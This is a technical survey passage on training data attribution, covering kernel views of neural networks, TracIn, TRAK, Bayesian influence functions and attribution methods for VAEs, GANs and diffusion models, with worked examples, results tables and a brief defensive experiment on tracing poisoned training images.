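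A direct update confirms this. The two examples' effects on $a$ cancel, so it stays at 0, while $b$ rises to 0.2. The example at $x = 1$ contributed 0.3 to the change in the output at $x = 2$, and the one at $x = -1$ contributed $-0.1$. Both have the same target, but fitting the point at $x = -1$ tilts the line downwards, which lowers the output at $x = 2$.

If training continues until the line fits both points, the example at $x = 1$ contributes a total of 1.5 and the example at $x = -1$ contributes $-0.5$, so $f(2)$ is 1. These totals happen to match what retraining would show. For instance, without the example at $x = -1$, $f(2)$ would be 1.5. But if the training set had two copies of the example at $x = 1$, the final line would be the same and each copy would get a contribution of 0.75, even though deleting either copy would change nothing. Splitting the contribution this way helps with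 crediting many web pages that state the same fact, but not with predicting the effect of deleting one of them.

### From one step to a whole training run

For a straight line the tangent kernel never changes. In a neural network the gradients change as the parameters move, and the kernel changes with them. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found an exception in 2018. In an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each parameter moves so little that the kernel stays fixed throughout training. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, gives the function such a network learns with squared loss:

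$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} K(x, x_i)\, [K^{-1}]_{ij}\, y_j.$$

Here $K^{-1}$ is the inverse of the table of similarities between training examples. In the two-point case, that table has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each training example has a weight of 0.5 and $f(2) = 0.5 \times (3 - 1) = 1$, as before. Realistic networks are usually outside this regime.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped the requirement of infinite width. If the steps are very small, adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

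$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \int \sum_i \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt,$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained model and $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel accumulated over training, $K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i) = \int K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$. Multiplying and dividing each term by it turns the sum into a kernel machine with weights

$$a_i = -\frac{\int \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt}{\int K_t(x, x_i)\, dt}.$$

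In this view, a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and the network in effect answers a query by comparing it with all of them at once.

Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine, $a_i$ depends on the query $x$, as Domingos acknowledges. Suppose training lasts one unit of time and the model fits a certain example halfway through, so that $\ell'$ is $-1$ in the first half and 0 in the second. For one query, the tangent kernel with that example is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second. For another, it is 3 and then 1. The path kernel is 2 in both cases, but the example contributes 0.5 to the first output and 1.5 to the second. So the path kernel between two inputs doesn't determine how much one affected the output for the other. And if the coefficients can vary with the query, practically any function can be written in this form. The sum over training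 is still correct, but the theorem's title overstates the result.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, partly fix this problem with an exact path kernel that also handles steps of ordinary size. During each step, it holds the training gradients fixed, because the optimiser computed them at the start, and averages the query's gradient along the line from the old parameters to the new ones. The changes from each step then add up exactly to the model's output. The weight of example $i$ at each step is $-\eta\,\ell'_i$, which doesn't depend on the query, so the trained model is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

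Merging them into a single kernel machine requires two further conditions. The untrained model must give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the final layer to zero. The loss derivative must stay constant during training. They meet this condition for classifiers by treating the log-probability as the model's output, since the loss is then minus the output for the correct class. This moves the model's remaining error from the weights into the kernel's gradients. The kernel must also treat the same input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a query, and computing it requires the parameters from every step of training.

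In principle the argument covers next-token prediction, which uses the same loss. But a fine-tuned language model starts from a pretrained one whose outputs already vary with the input, so the sum could explain only what fine-tuning added. The experiments used small classifiers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) reports that the kernel's predictions agreed extremely closely with a network's on 100 test points. On a toy problem with three clusters of points, the predictions were also confident in regions far from any training point, so high similarity under this kernel doesn't imply that two inputs look alike.

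### When training changes the kernel

Domingos also concludes that deep learning only selects among predefined features, namely the gradients of a predefined function, rather than discovering new representations of the data. But the gradients depend on the current parameters, which depend on the examples the model has already been trained on. An example can therefore change how similar two other inputs are to the model, and the kernel sum doesn't include this effect in the example's contribution.

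A model with four parameters shows how large the omission can be. Its output for the input $(x_1, x_2)$ is

$$f = u_1 v_1 x_1 + u_2 v_2 x_2,$$

and all four parameters start at 0.1. Train it in small steps, first on the input $(1, 0)$ with a target of 1, then on $(1, 1)$ with a target of 2. The first example raises $u_1$ and $v_1$ to 1. Changes to them now have ten times as much effect on the output as changes to $u_2$ and $v_2$, so the second example mostly adjusts the first pair. The model ends up answering 0.02 for the query $(0, 1)$. If it had trained only on $(1, 1)$, it would have treated the two features alike and answered 1.

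So the first example changed the answer from 1 to 0.02. Yet the example and the query use different parameters, so their tangent kernel is zero throughout training and the example contributes zero to the kernel sum. The sum shows exactly how much each step moved the output, but not why the later steps had the effects they did.

Lin looked for learned features in the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel at the end of training. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input in a dataset, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues show the patterns to which the model's gradients respond most. For the straight line $ax + b$ and the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$, which correspond to the intercept and the slope.

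The first test was a small network that adds two numbers modulo 29, a task for which researchers know the learned algorithm. The network represents each number by sines and cosines and combines them into sines and cosines of the sum. Lin found two groups of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. The first group contained the sines and cosines of the separate inputs almost exactly, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28. The second contained those of the sum, with an overlap of 26.5, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

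The first group was there before training because it comes from the form of the inputs and the network. The second appeared only during training, so a kernel computed at the start would have missed the features that solve the problem. The second group's overlap with the waves for the sum rose during training, fastest around when the network began to generalise to unseen pairs of numbers. A one-layer transformer, the type of network used in most language models, gave similar results.

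Lin then tested Gemma-3-270M, a small generative language model, on 1,024 short passages from simple stories to see whether any of the top 25 eigenvectors in each layer could identify grammatical properties of the next word. Lin scored each eigenvector by the chance that it ranks a passage whose next word has the property above one whose next word doesn't. The best eigenvector reached 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.718 for the main directions of variation in the model's internal activations. It did better on 13 of the 14 properties. Lin didn't test whether changing these features would change the model's behaviour, so the evidence is only correlational.

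### TracIn and TRAK

Storing the gradients from every step of a long training run is impractical. TracIn, the variant of gradient similarity that uses a few saved checkpoints, avoids this. For a training example $z_i$ and a query $q$, its score is

$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(q;\theta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size at checkpoint $k$. Each loss gradient is a loss derivative times an output gradient, so every term equals $\eta_k\, \ell'_i\, \ell'_q\, K_k(x_q, x_i)$. This is the integral from the path-kernel theorem, with the query's loss in place of its output, and the checkpoints serve as samples of the path. TracIn therefore needs none of the division that made Domingos's weights depend on the query.

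Crude sampling of checkpoints can still rank the training examples correctly. In the straight-line example, the point at $x = 1$ contributes 1.34 to $f(2)$ over the first ten steps. Using only the checkpoints at the start and after five steps, and counting each for five steps, gives 1.99. This overestimates the other point's contribution by the same factor, so the order and ratio of the two contributions are still correct. In a larger model, different examples matter at different stages, and using checkpoints from the wrong stage could miss some of them altogether.

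TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, works from the end of training instead. It combines the tangent kernel with the counterfactual question, by treating the trained network as a simpler model whose response to deleting an example has a known formula. It has five steps:

1. Linearise. Take the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the output and replace it with its first-order approximation around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
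2. Project at random. Compress each gradient to a manageable list $\phi$ with a random matrix, as in TrackStar.
3. Reweight. Compute the scores
$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top Q,$$
where the rows of $\Phi$ are the training examples' shortened gradients and $Q$ multiplies each example's score by $1 - p_i$, the probability the model gives to wrong answers on it.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, so that the scores depend less on chance.
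5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The inverse matrix in the third step discounts shared directions, as in TrackStar. In the straight-line example, it reduces the similarity between the query and the point at $x = 1$ from 3 to 1.5, or to 0.75 for each copy if the point appears twice. Because of the factor $1 - p_i$, an example the model gets right with a probability of 0.99 counts a fortieth as much as one at 0.6, other things being equal. Park and colleagues point out that the same formula follows from an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The kernel and counterfactual views can therefore lead to the same calculation.

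Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify whether a sentence answers a question. For these classifiers, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels, which fit scores to the results of thousands of retrained models, with over 100 times less computation on average. Park and colleagues also used TRAK to trace facts in mT5-small, a generative model with 300 million parameters. The formulas apply to generative language models because choosing the next token is also a classification.

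### Replacing the network with a kernel model

If a network really behaves like a kernel machine, it should be possible to build the kernel machine and check that it gives the same answers. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, did this with the tangent kernel from the end of training. They normalised it so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, then fitted new weights $W$ and a constant $b$ to the network's own training data. The contribution of example $i$ to the score for class $c$ is

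$$W_{c,i}\, K(x, x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N},$$

and the contributions of all $N$ examples add up to the kernel model's score.

Earlier studies had checked such surrogates by their accuracy, but two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Engel and colleagues instead compared how the network and its surrogate ranked test inputs by the probability of the correct class. In eight experiments with image classifiers and BERT, Kendall's rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88. A correlation of 0.78, the figure for BERT, means that the two models put about 89% of pairs of inputs in the same order. The agreement is close, but the surrogate can still easily be wrong about a particular output. The surrogate's weights are also newly fitted, so agreement shows that the network's gradients contain enough information to reproduce its answers, but not that the network reaches them in the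 same way.

They also tried to trace poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of a set of training images and gave those images a false label, which taught the network to give that label to any image with a yellow square. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. Using the tangent kernel to measure similarity caught every poisoned image, and almost every flag was correct. With a kernel based only on the network's last layer, fewer than 2% of the flags were correct.

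Tracing the poison did not require a faithful surrogate. Without the normalisation, the kernel traced poisoned images almost perfectly even though the rank correlation on them was only 0.125. A harmful behaviour spread across thousands of differently worded texts would be a harder test than a yellow square, which is easy to match.

Engel and colleagues found that each output depended on the bulk of the training set, never mainly on a few examples. They warn that showing only the top few images can mislead. TRAK's last step, by contrast, assumes that each output depends on only a few examples. Part of the disagreement may come from the normalisation, which spreads the contributions more evenly. But Grosse and colleagues, who did not normalise in this way, also found influence spread across many texts in large language models, so the warning probably applies to generated text too.

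The full kernel took 389 hours to compute for one image classifier and 1,200 hours for BERT. Random projection reduced these times to 1.1 hours for the classifier and 22 minutes for BERT, with only slightly lower correlations. The amount of computation also grows with the number of possible outputs, which is a serious problem for a language model that chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

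### Similarity under small changes to the weights

An alternative to comparing gradients is to make many small changes to the parameters and see which texts' losses rise and fall together. If the model uses the same parts of the network to predict two texts, the same changes should raise the loss on both.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, turn this into an attribution method. They consider a cloud of parameter settings $w$ around the trained ones, $w^*$, with settings more probable the lower their total loss and the closer they are to $w^*$:

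$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\, \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\beta_i$ is its weight, normally 1. Giving an example more weight shifts the cloud. Differentiating the average of a query $f$ over the cloud gives the Bayesian influence function:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial \beta_i} = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_i] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, f).$$

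If the query is the loss on some text, a positive covariance means that more weight on the training example would lower that loss.

For a small, bell-shaped cloud, this reduces to methods described earlier. If the cloud is equally wide in every direction, the covariance is proportional to gradient similarity. If it is narrower in directions where the loss curves more steeply, the result is the damped influence function. For example, with the gradients $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and curvatures of 4 and 0.5, the parameters have variances of $1/4$ and 2 if we ignore the pull towards $w^*$. The covariance is then $2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} - 1 \times 2 = -1.5$, the same value the influence function gave. In a wider cloud, the covariance also includes effects that gradients and Hessians do not capture.

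Kreer and colleagues sample the cloud by repeatedly taking a small training step, pulling the parameters back towards $w^*$ and adding random noise. At each sample they only need to run the model on the examples and record the losses. These losses also give a score for every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, a generative language model, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three".

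On image classifiers, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity. On Pythia-14M, a very small language model, it did worse than EK-FAC, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they tried, at least for a few hundred training sequences, but retraining those models to check its accuracy would have taken too much compute. The speed is promising for generative models, but the evidence of accuracy comes almost entirely from classifiers.

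In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the same covariance to map how a model groups its inputs. They first trained a small transformer on both addition and division modulo 97. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and the kernel separated the two tasks into distinct clusters. It also put divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero, in their own cluster. For an image classifier, the kernel arranged 10,000 photographs in a way that resembled a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts, with animals apart from objects and dogs apart from birds.

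The untrained classifier's kernel had no such structure. Animals and objects separated early in training, dogs formed a distinct group later, and finer distinctions came last. This fits Lin's finding that much of the similarity a kernel explanation relies on comes from training. Adam and colleagues tested only classifiers and arithmetic. They describe the kernel as a way to generate hypotheses, because the losses on two examples can move together without either example influencing the other.

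Susceptibilities extend the idea to the parts of a network. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measure how the loss on a token in its context varies together with a quantity tied to one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Repeating this for every head gives each token a list of numbers that describes how the network would respond to more of that token in that context.

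They computed these lists for 780,000 tokens with Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, whereas "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. About half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break internal activations into simpler parts, had found in a slightly larger model. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although searching those models directly found fewer clusters. Susceptibilities are thus among the better-tested kernel-style methods on generative models, but they explain what kinds of prediction a model has learned to distinguish, not which training texts produced a given answer.

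### Kernels over sets of examples

All of these methods give each training example a separate score, so they can't express the case in which two examples matter only together. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use a kernel to compare whole training sets instead. The similarity of two subsets, $s$ and $s'$, falls with the number of items that are in one but not the other:

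$$k(s, s') = e^{-\gamma\, d(s, s')}.$$

Their surrogate uses the results of training on similar subsets to predict the result for a new one. Retraining on those subsets would take a lot of compute, so they linearise the model once and estimate the results from its gradients, with average errors between 0.4% and 2.4%.

They compared linear datamodeling scores on two arithmetic tasks with a small transformer and on two tasks with the language model Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the items were example questions and answers in the prompt, so those results concern what the model learns from a prompt, not from its training data.

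| Method | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | Sentiment | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Kernel over subsets | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

TRAK scores low here, although it works well on image classifiers. Even the best method leaves much of the variation unexplained. The influence functions here used repeated multiplication rather than EK-FAC. The kernel outperforms the linear surrogate, which adds up the items' effects, and this suggests that the items interact.

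Turning those interactions into an explanation is harder. To score a single item, Zhang and colleagues average the predictions for all sampled subsets that contain it, which reduces its interactions to one number again. Choosing the four highest-scoring examples for a prompt gave a loss of 0.16 on the sentiment task, compared with 0.20 for the linear surrogate, but results varied by about 0.1 between runs.

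## Explaining image generators by their training images

A diffusion model's training loss is only a proxy for the probability of an image, and some other image generators lack even a proxy. To trace a generated image to training images, researchers therefore have to choose what to measure before they can rank the training images. Several of the choices that work best have little theoretical justification.

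### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

The first studies covered two kinds of generator common before diffusion models. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers with some random variation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. Its loss adds the rebuilding error to a penalty that keeps the lists close to a standard distribution, so that decoding a list drawn from that distribution gives a new image.

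Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, asked which training images most reduce the loss on a given image. They tried Koh and Liang's Hessian-based formula and found it inaccurate, possibly because Hessian-vector products are unstable. The formula also assumes a convex loss, which an autoencoder doesn't have. Their method, VAE-TracIn, sums over checkpoints, as TracIn does, and averages each gradient over several random draws from the encoder.

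As a check, they tested whether a training image had more influence on itself than any other image did. This held for at least 99% of the handwritten digits they tried, but for only about 61% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They suspect the model had not fitted the photographs well.

In TracIn, an image's influence on itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, $\sum_k \lVert \nabla L(x;\theta_k) \rVert^2$, so it is large for images that are hard for the model to fit. Kong and Chaudhuri found that this self-influence rose with the loss. It was highest for images that were hard to recognise or had strong contrast, and lowest for images with common shapes or plain backgrounds. Self-influence can help clean unlabelled data. When Kong and Chaudhuri mixed 1,000 faces into the photographs, sorting by self-influence detected the faces with an area under the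 detection curve of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

Influence on other images was harder to interpret. About 40% of the training digits that most raised the loss on a test digit showed the same digit in a different style. For photographs, the most helpful training images tended to be bright or high-contrast ones, which affect many images at once.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) raises a different problem. It consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns only from the discriminator's reactions and never sees a training image. Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced the effect of a training image from one network to the other. Let $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_G$ be the differences that leaving out the image makes to the two networks' parameters.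 At each later step, the generator's difference becomes approximately

$$\Delta_G^{\text{new}} = (I - \eta J_{GG})\,\Delta_G - \eta J_{GD}\,\Delta_D,$$

where $J_{GG}$ and $J_{GD}$ describe how the generator's gradient changes with its own parameters and with the discriminator's. Suppose each network has a single parameter, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $J_{GD}$ is 2. If leaving out an image shifts the discriminator by 0.05, the generator shifts by $-0.01$ one step later. An ordinary Hessian has only one network and one loss, so it can't carry the effect across.

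A GAN's loss is also a poor measure of image quality, because it depends on how good the discriminator is. Terashita and colleagues therefore used standard quality measures as the query, such as the distance between real and generated images in a classifier's features. Their estimates agreed with actual retraining better than chance, but the agreement fell as they traced the effect through more epochs (passes over the data), since every step adds an approximation error. Tracing only the last epoch was still useful for a generator of handwritten digits that produced too many 1s. The method marked many training images of 1s as harmful. When they repeated the last epoch without the 25,000 images rated most harmful, half of the training set, some random inputs that had produced a 1 produced other digits. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) derives two estimators of this kind and compares bounds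 on their errors.

### Which quantity to differentiate in a diffusion model

The obvious query for a diffusion model is its training loss on the generated image. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) first used a version of TRAK that compares gradients of this loss. They then found by accident that gradients of other quantities worked better, even for predicting the training loss itself. Their method, D-TRAK, uses gradients of the average squared size of the network's noise estimate, $\lVert \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$. This quantity leaves out the true noise, and nothing in the theory of influence functions suggests using it.

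Linear datamodeling scores were measured for images generated by two models. One was a small diffusion model trained on two categories of photographs, and the other was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on paintings.

| Method | Photographs, 10 noise levels | Photographs, 100 noise levels | Paintings, 10 noise levels | Paintings, 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
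| TRAK with the training loss | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D-TRAK | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Comparing raw pixels scored 0.05 on the photographs and 0.03 on the paintings. D-TRAK did better with 10 noise levels than TRAK did with 100, using about a tenth as many gradients. TRAK was also sensitive to the choice of checkpoint. With 1,000 noise levels and the best checkpoint, TRAK came close to D-TRAK on the paintings, but finding that checkpoint requires computing the attributions many times.

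The two gradients suggest a partial explanation:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\left[2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^\top \nabla \epsilon_\theta\right], \qquad \nabla \lVert \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top \nabla \epsilon_\theta\right].$$

Both gradients contain $\nabla \epsilon_\theta$, which describes how the network's output responds to its parameters. The training-loss gradient multiplies this by the network's error, which is small and erratic in a trained model. Suppose that in two draws the true noise at one pixel is 0.8, the network estimates 0.75 and 0.85, and the output has a sensitivity of 2 to some parameter. The training-loss gradients are $-0.2$ and 0.2, which cancel. The other gradients are 3.0 and 3.4, which preserve the sensitivity. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) also attributes the noise in the training-loss gradients to the loss's randomness.

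Zheng and colleagues tested this by blending the two formulas. The training loss gave the worst scores of any blend, and scores rose in both directions away from it. Even using the random noise itself as the multiplier, at one extreme, worked better than using the network's actual error. The researchers say they can't fully explain why.

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, kept closer to the theory and improved the Hessian approximation instead. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats part of the calculation as linear in the parameters, and for a diffusion model that part can be chosen in more than one way. Earlier methods, including D-TRAK, had in effect treated $e^{-L}$ as linear. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treated only the network's noise estimate as linear, which is a weaker assumption. They approximated the matrix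 with K-FAC, estimating it from targets made by adding fresh random noise to the network's own output, much as Grosse and colleagues sampled tokens from a language model's predictions.

They report better results than the earlier methods, both on the linear datamodeling score and when they retrained without the top-ranked images, and their method needed no special tuning. They also tried several stand-ins for the probability of generating an image. So a carefully chosen Hessian can make up for much of what is lost by using the training loss, and D-TRAK's success doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

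### Unlearning the generated image

Another approach trains the model to forget the generated image and then looks for the training images that the model has also partly forgotten. Like Berdoz and colleagues' method for text, it relies on the symmetry of the influence function, so it needs only the training images' losses before and after unlearning, not their gradients. Choi and colleagues use unlearning in this way for music.

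The drawback is that the whole computation has to be repeated for each query. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) describes how MUCS, a recent unlearning method, needs a separate round of fine-tuning for every generated image, followed by a pass over the whole training set at many noise levels. With 50,000 training images and 32 noise draws for each, that pass alone takes 1.6 million runs of the network.

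### From gradient scores to embeddings

Liu and colleagues object to using a loss as the query at all, because a change in the loss need not change the picture. A diffusion model makes a picture by following its own noise estimates, so they ask how much those estimates would change near the generated image if training image $z_i$ were missing. With $F_\theta$ for the network's output, $\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}$ for the generated image after adding noise $n$ at level $\sigma$, and $w_\sigma$ for a weight that depends on the noise level, the quantity is

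$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[w_\sigma \left\lVert F_\theta(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) - F_{\theta \setminus i}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) \right\rVert^2\right].$$

*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), or DAS, had started from a similar comparison for one type of diffusion model. To avoid retraining, Liu and colleagues add up all the network's outputs into one number, take its gradient $g$, and use

$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\left[\left(g(q)^\top G^{-1} g(z_i)\right)^2\right],$$

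where $G$ is a K-FAC approximation of the average of $gg^\top$. They also normalise the gradients and drop the weight $w_\sigma$. The resulting method is TID. Its score has two odd properties. A change that brightens half of the picture and darkens the other half could cancel out in the sum. And because of the square, the score can't distinguish a training image that pushed the model towards the picture from one that pushed it away.

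They tested the methods by retraining, but did not use the linear datamodeling score. For each dataset, they generated 20 images. For each image, they removed the top-ranked 2% of training images, retrained the model from scratch and generated again from the same starting noise. They then compared the changes with those after random removal. A result of 0.5 means the changes were no larger than after random removal, and 1 means they were always larger.

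| Method | CIFAR-10 | Paintings (ArtBench-10) | Captioned photographs (MS-COCO) | Main work for each new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 | One run of an image encoder |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | Gradients for the query |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Gradients for the query |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | Fine-tuning and a pass over the training set |
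| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 | Gradients for the whole training set |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | A few runs of the network |

On captioned photographs, plain visual similarity did about as well as most of the attribution methods. The test is also coarse, because removing the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images at once took out about 30% of the training set. A generated image may therefore have changed because of training images chosen for the other 19.

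TID recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries, because storing them for CIFAR-10 would take about a petabyte. TIDE, the last method in the table, avoids this by training a small network to reproduce TID's rankings. The network uses the diffusion model's internal activations to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers, and two images with similar lists get a high score. In each training batch, TID scores every pair of images, and TIDE learns to match the resulting order, with most of the weight on the top of the ranking. On generated images, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.89.

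Preparing TIDE for CIFAR-10 took 3.8 hours on one processor and 0.15 gigabytes of storage, compared with 18.1 hours and 3.3 gigabytes for DAS. After that, attributing an image takes milliseconds, which is less time than generating it and four to five orders of magnitude less than TID or MUCS takes. But each TIDE network works only for the model and dataset it learned from, and the test images were at most 64 pixels wide.

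Liu and colleagues also changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10, which helps to sort out the earlier disagreements:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| TID | 0.84 |
| Differentiates the squared output, as in D-TRAK | 0.81 |
| Differentiates the training loss | 0.76 |
| Different random noise for each image | 0.76 |
| Gradients not normalised | 0.78 |
| Gauss-Newton matrix from sampled targets | 0.79 |
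| Restores the error and leverage terms | 0.84 |

The training loss again did worst. Using the same noise for both images in a comparison mattered just as much, because otherwise the noise accounts for part of the difference between their gradients. The sampled Gauss-Newton matrix that Mlodozeniec and colleagues preferred did worse here, but this test used a different query and normalised gradients, so it doesn't contradict their result. The error and leverage terms, which an exact derivation requires, made no real difference.

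Averaging over noise takes a lot of computation for large images and video. Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, reduce this computation by encoding each training example once and reusing the encoding with many noise draws. They also spread the draws evenly, for example by dividing the range of noise levels into ten equal bands and drawing one level from each. For video attribution and a related task, this gave equally precise gradients with a third to a half of the computation.

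### Following the denoising path

A single score per training image doesn't show when in the denoising process that image mattered. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image might have contributed to the dog and another to the style, perhaps at different stages. Journey-TRAK, an early adaptation of TRAK, attributes the noisy intermediate pictures, rather than the final one, to training images. It scored 0.12 with 100 noise levels when Zheng and colleagues used it on finished photographs, which was lower than ordinary TRAK, but it wasn't designed for finished images.

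Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, record a whole trajectory. At each stage they run the network twice on the same noisy image, once with a description such as "red triangle" and once with "blue triangle", and subtract one run's internal activations from the other's. The difference is mostly the network's response to the colour. They join the differences from all the stages into one list per image, then use a kernel to compare the generated image's list with each training image's. Like TRAK's, the kernel gives less weight to patterns common across the training set.

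In Zhang and colleagues' simplest test, the model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and then had to draw red triangles. Each query concerned either shape or colour, and about 93% of the training images ranked in the top ten had the right shape or colour for that query. This shows that the method can separate two features of one picture, but not that removing those training images would change the picture. The researchers also derive a formula for the effect of removing an image, but it covers only the kernel comparison, not a retrained model.

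### Why diffusion models generalise before they memorise

A model with the lowest possible diffusion training loss would only reproduce its training images. The loss measures how well the network recovers an original image from a noisy copy, and the only originals are those in the training set. Yet practical models mostly produce new images. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses the tangent kernel to explain why.

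Take $n$ training images of $d$ numbers each, with $m$ noisy copies of every image, and let $G$ be the table of tangent-kernel similarities between all $nm$ copies. In a very wide network the kernel stays fixed, so the network amounts to a linear model on fixed random features, namely its gradients at the random starting weights. Each eigenvector of $G$ is a pattern across the noisy copies. After training for time $\tau$, the model has learned a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ to the fraction

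$$1 - e^{-d\tau\lambda/(nm)}.$$

Urfin and colleagues prove that, when there are many more images than numbers per image, the relevant eigenvalues form two groups. The large ones are proportional to $nm/d$, and their patterns follow the broad directions in which the images vary. The small ones are proportional to $m$, and their patterns follow the noise added to particular images. Substituting these eigenvalues into the formula gives a rate of about 1 for broad structure and about $d/n$ for memorisation, so more data delays memorisation without slowing the learning of broad structure.

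Leaving out the constants, suppose there are 100 times as many images as numbers per image. After 5 units of training, the model has learned 99% of the broad structure and 5% of the memorised detail. After 300 units, it has learned 95% of the detail. With ten times as many images, it would have learned only 26% of the detail after 300 units.

The small group appears only if the model is trained on each image with more than one draw of noise. An original stands out because a cluster of noisy copies all lead back to it. Ordinary training creates such clusters because it draws new noise each time it returns to an image.

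The proof treats one noise level at a time and assumes that the network's kernel doesn't change, conditions that real image generators don't satisfy. But Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups in networks of ordinary width trained on photographs of faces. A penalty aimed at the second group also suppressed memorisation in those networks, which is good evidence that the patterns in that group cause it.

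The test by Liu and colleagues fits this account. When they removed a random third of the training images, the regenerated pictures became only 2% to 3% less similar to the originals. A model that has learned mainly broad structure has learned it from the whole collection, so most generated images probably have no small set of sources. When a model has memorised a training image, however, that one image can account for nearly the whole output.

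### Copied and private images

Memorisation should also increase the curvature of the negative log-probability around a picture, measured as the picture changes rather than as the parameters change. Suppose real images have a variance of 1 in some direction and the added noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1. For a model that has learned the real distribution, the curvature in that direction is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, or about 1. Around an isolated memorised image, all the nearby probability comes from noisy copies of that image, so the curvature is $1/\sigma^2$, or 100.

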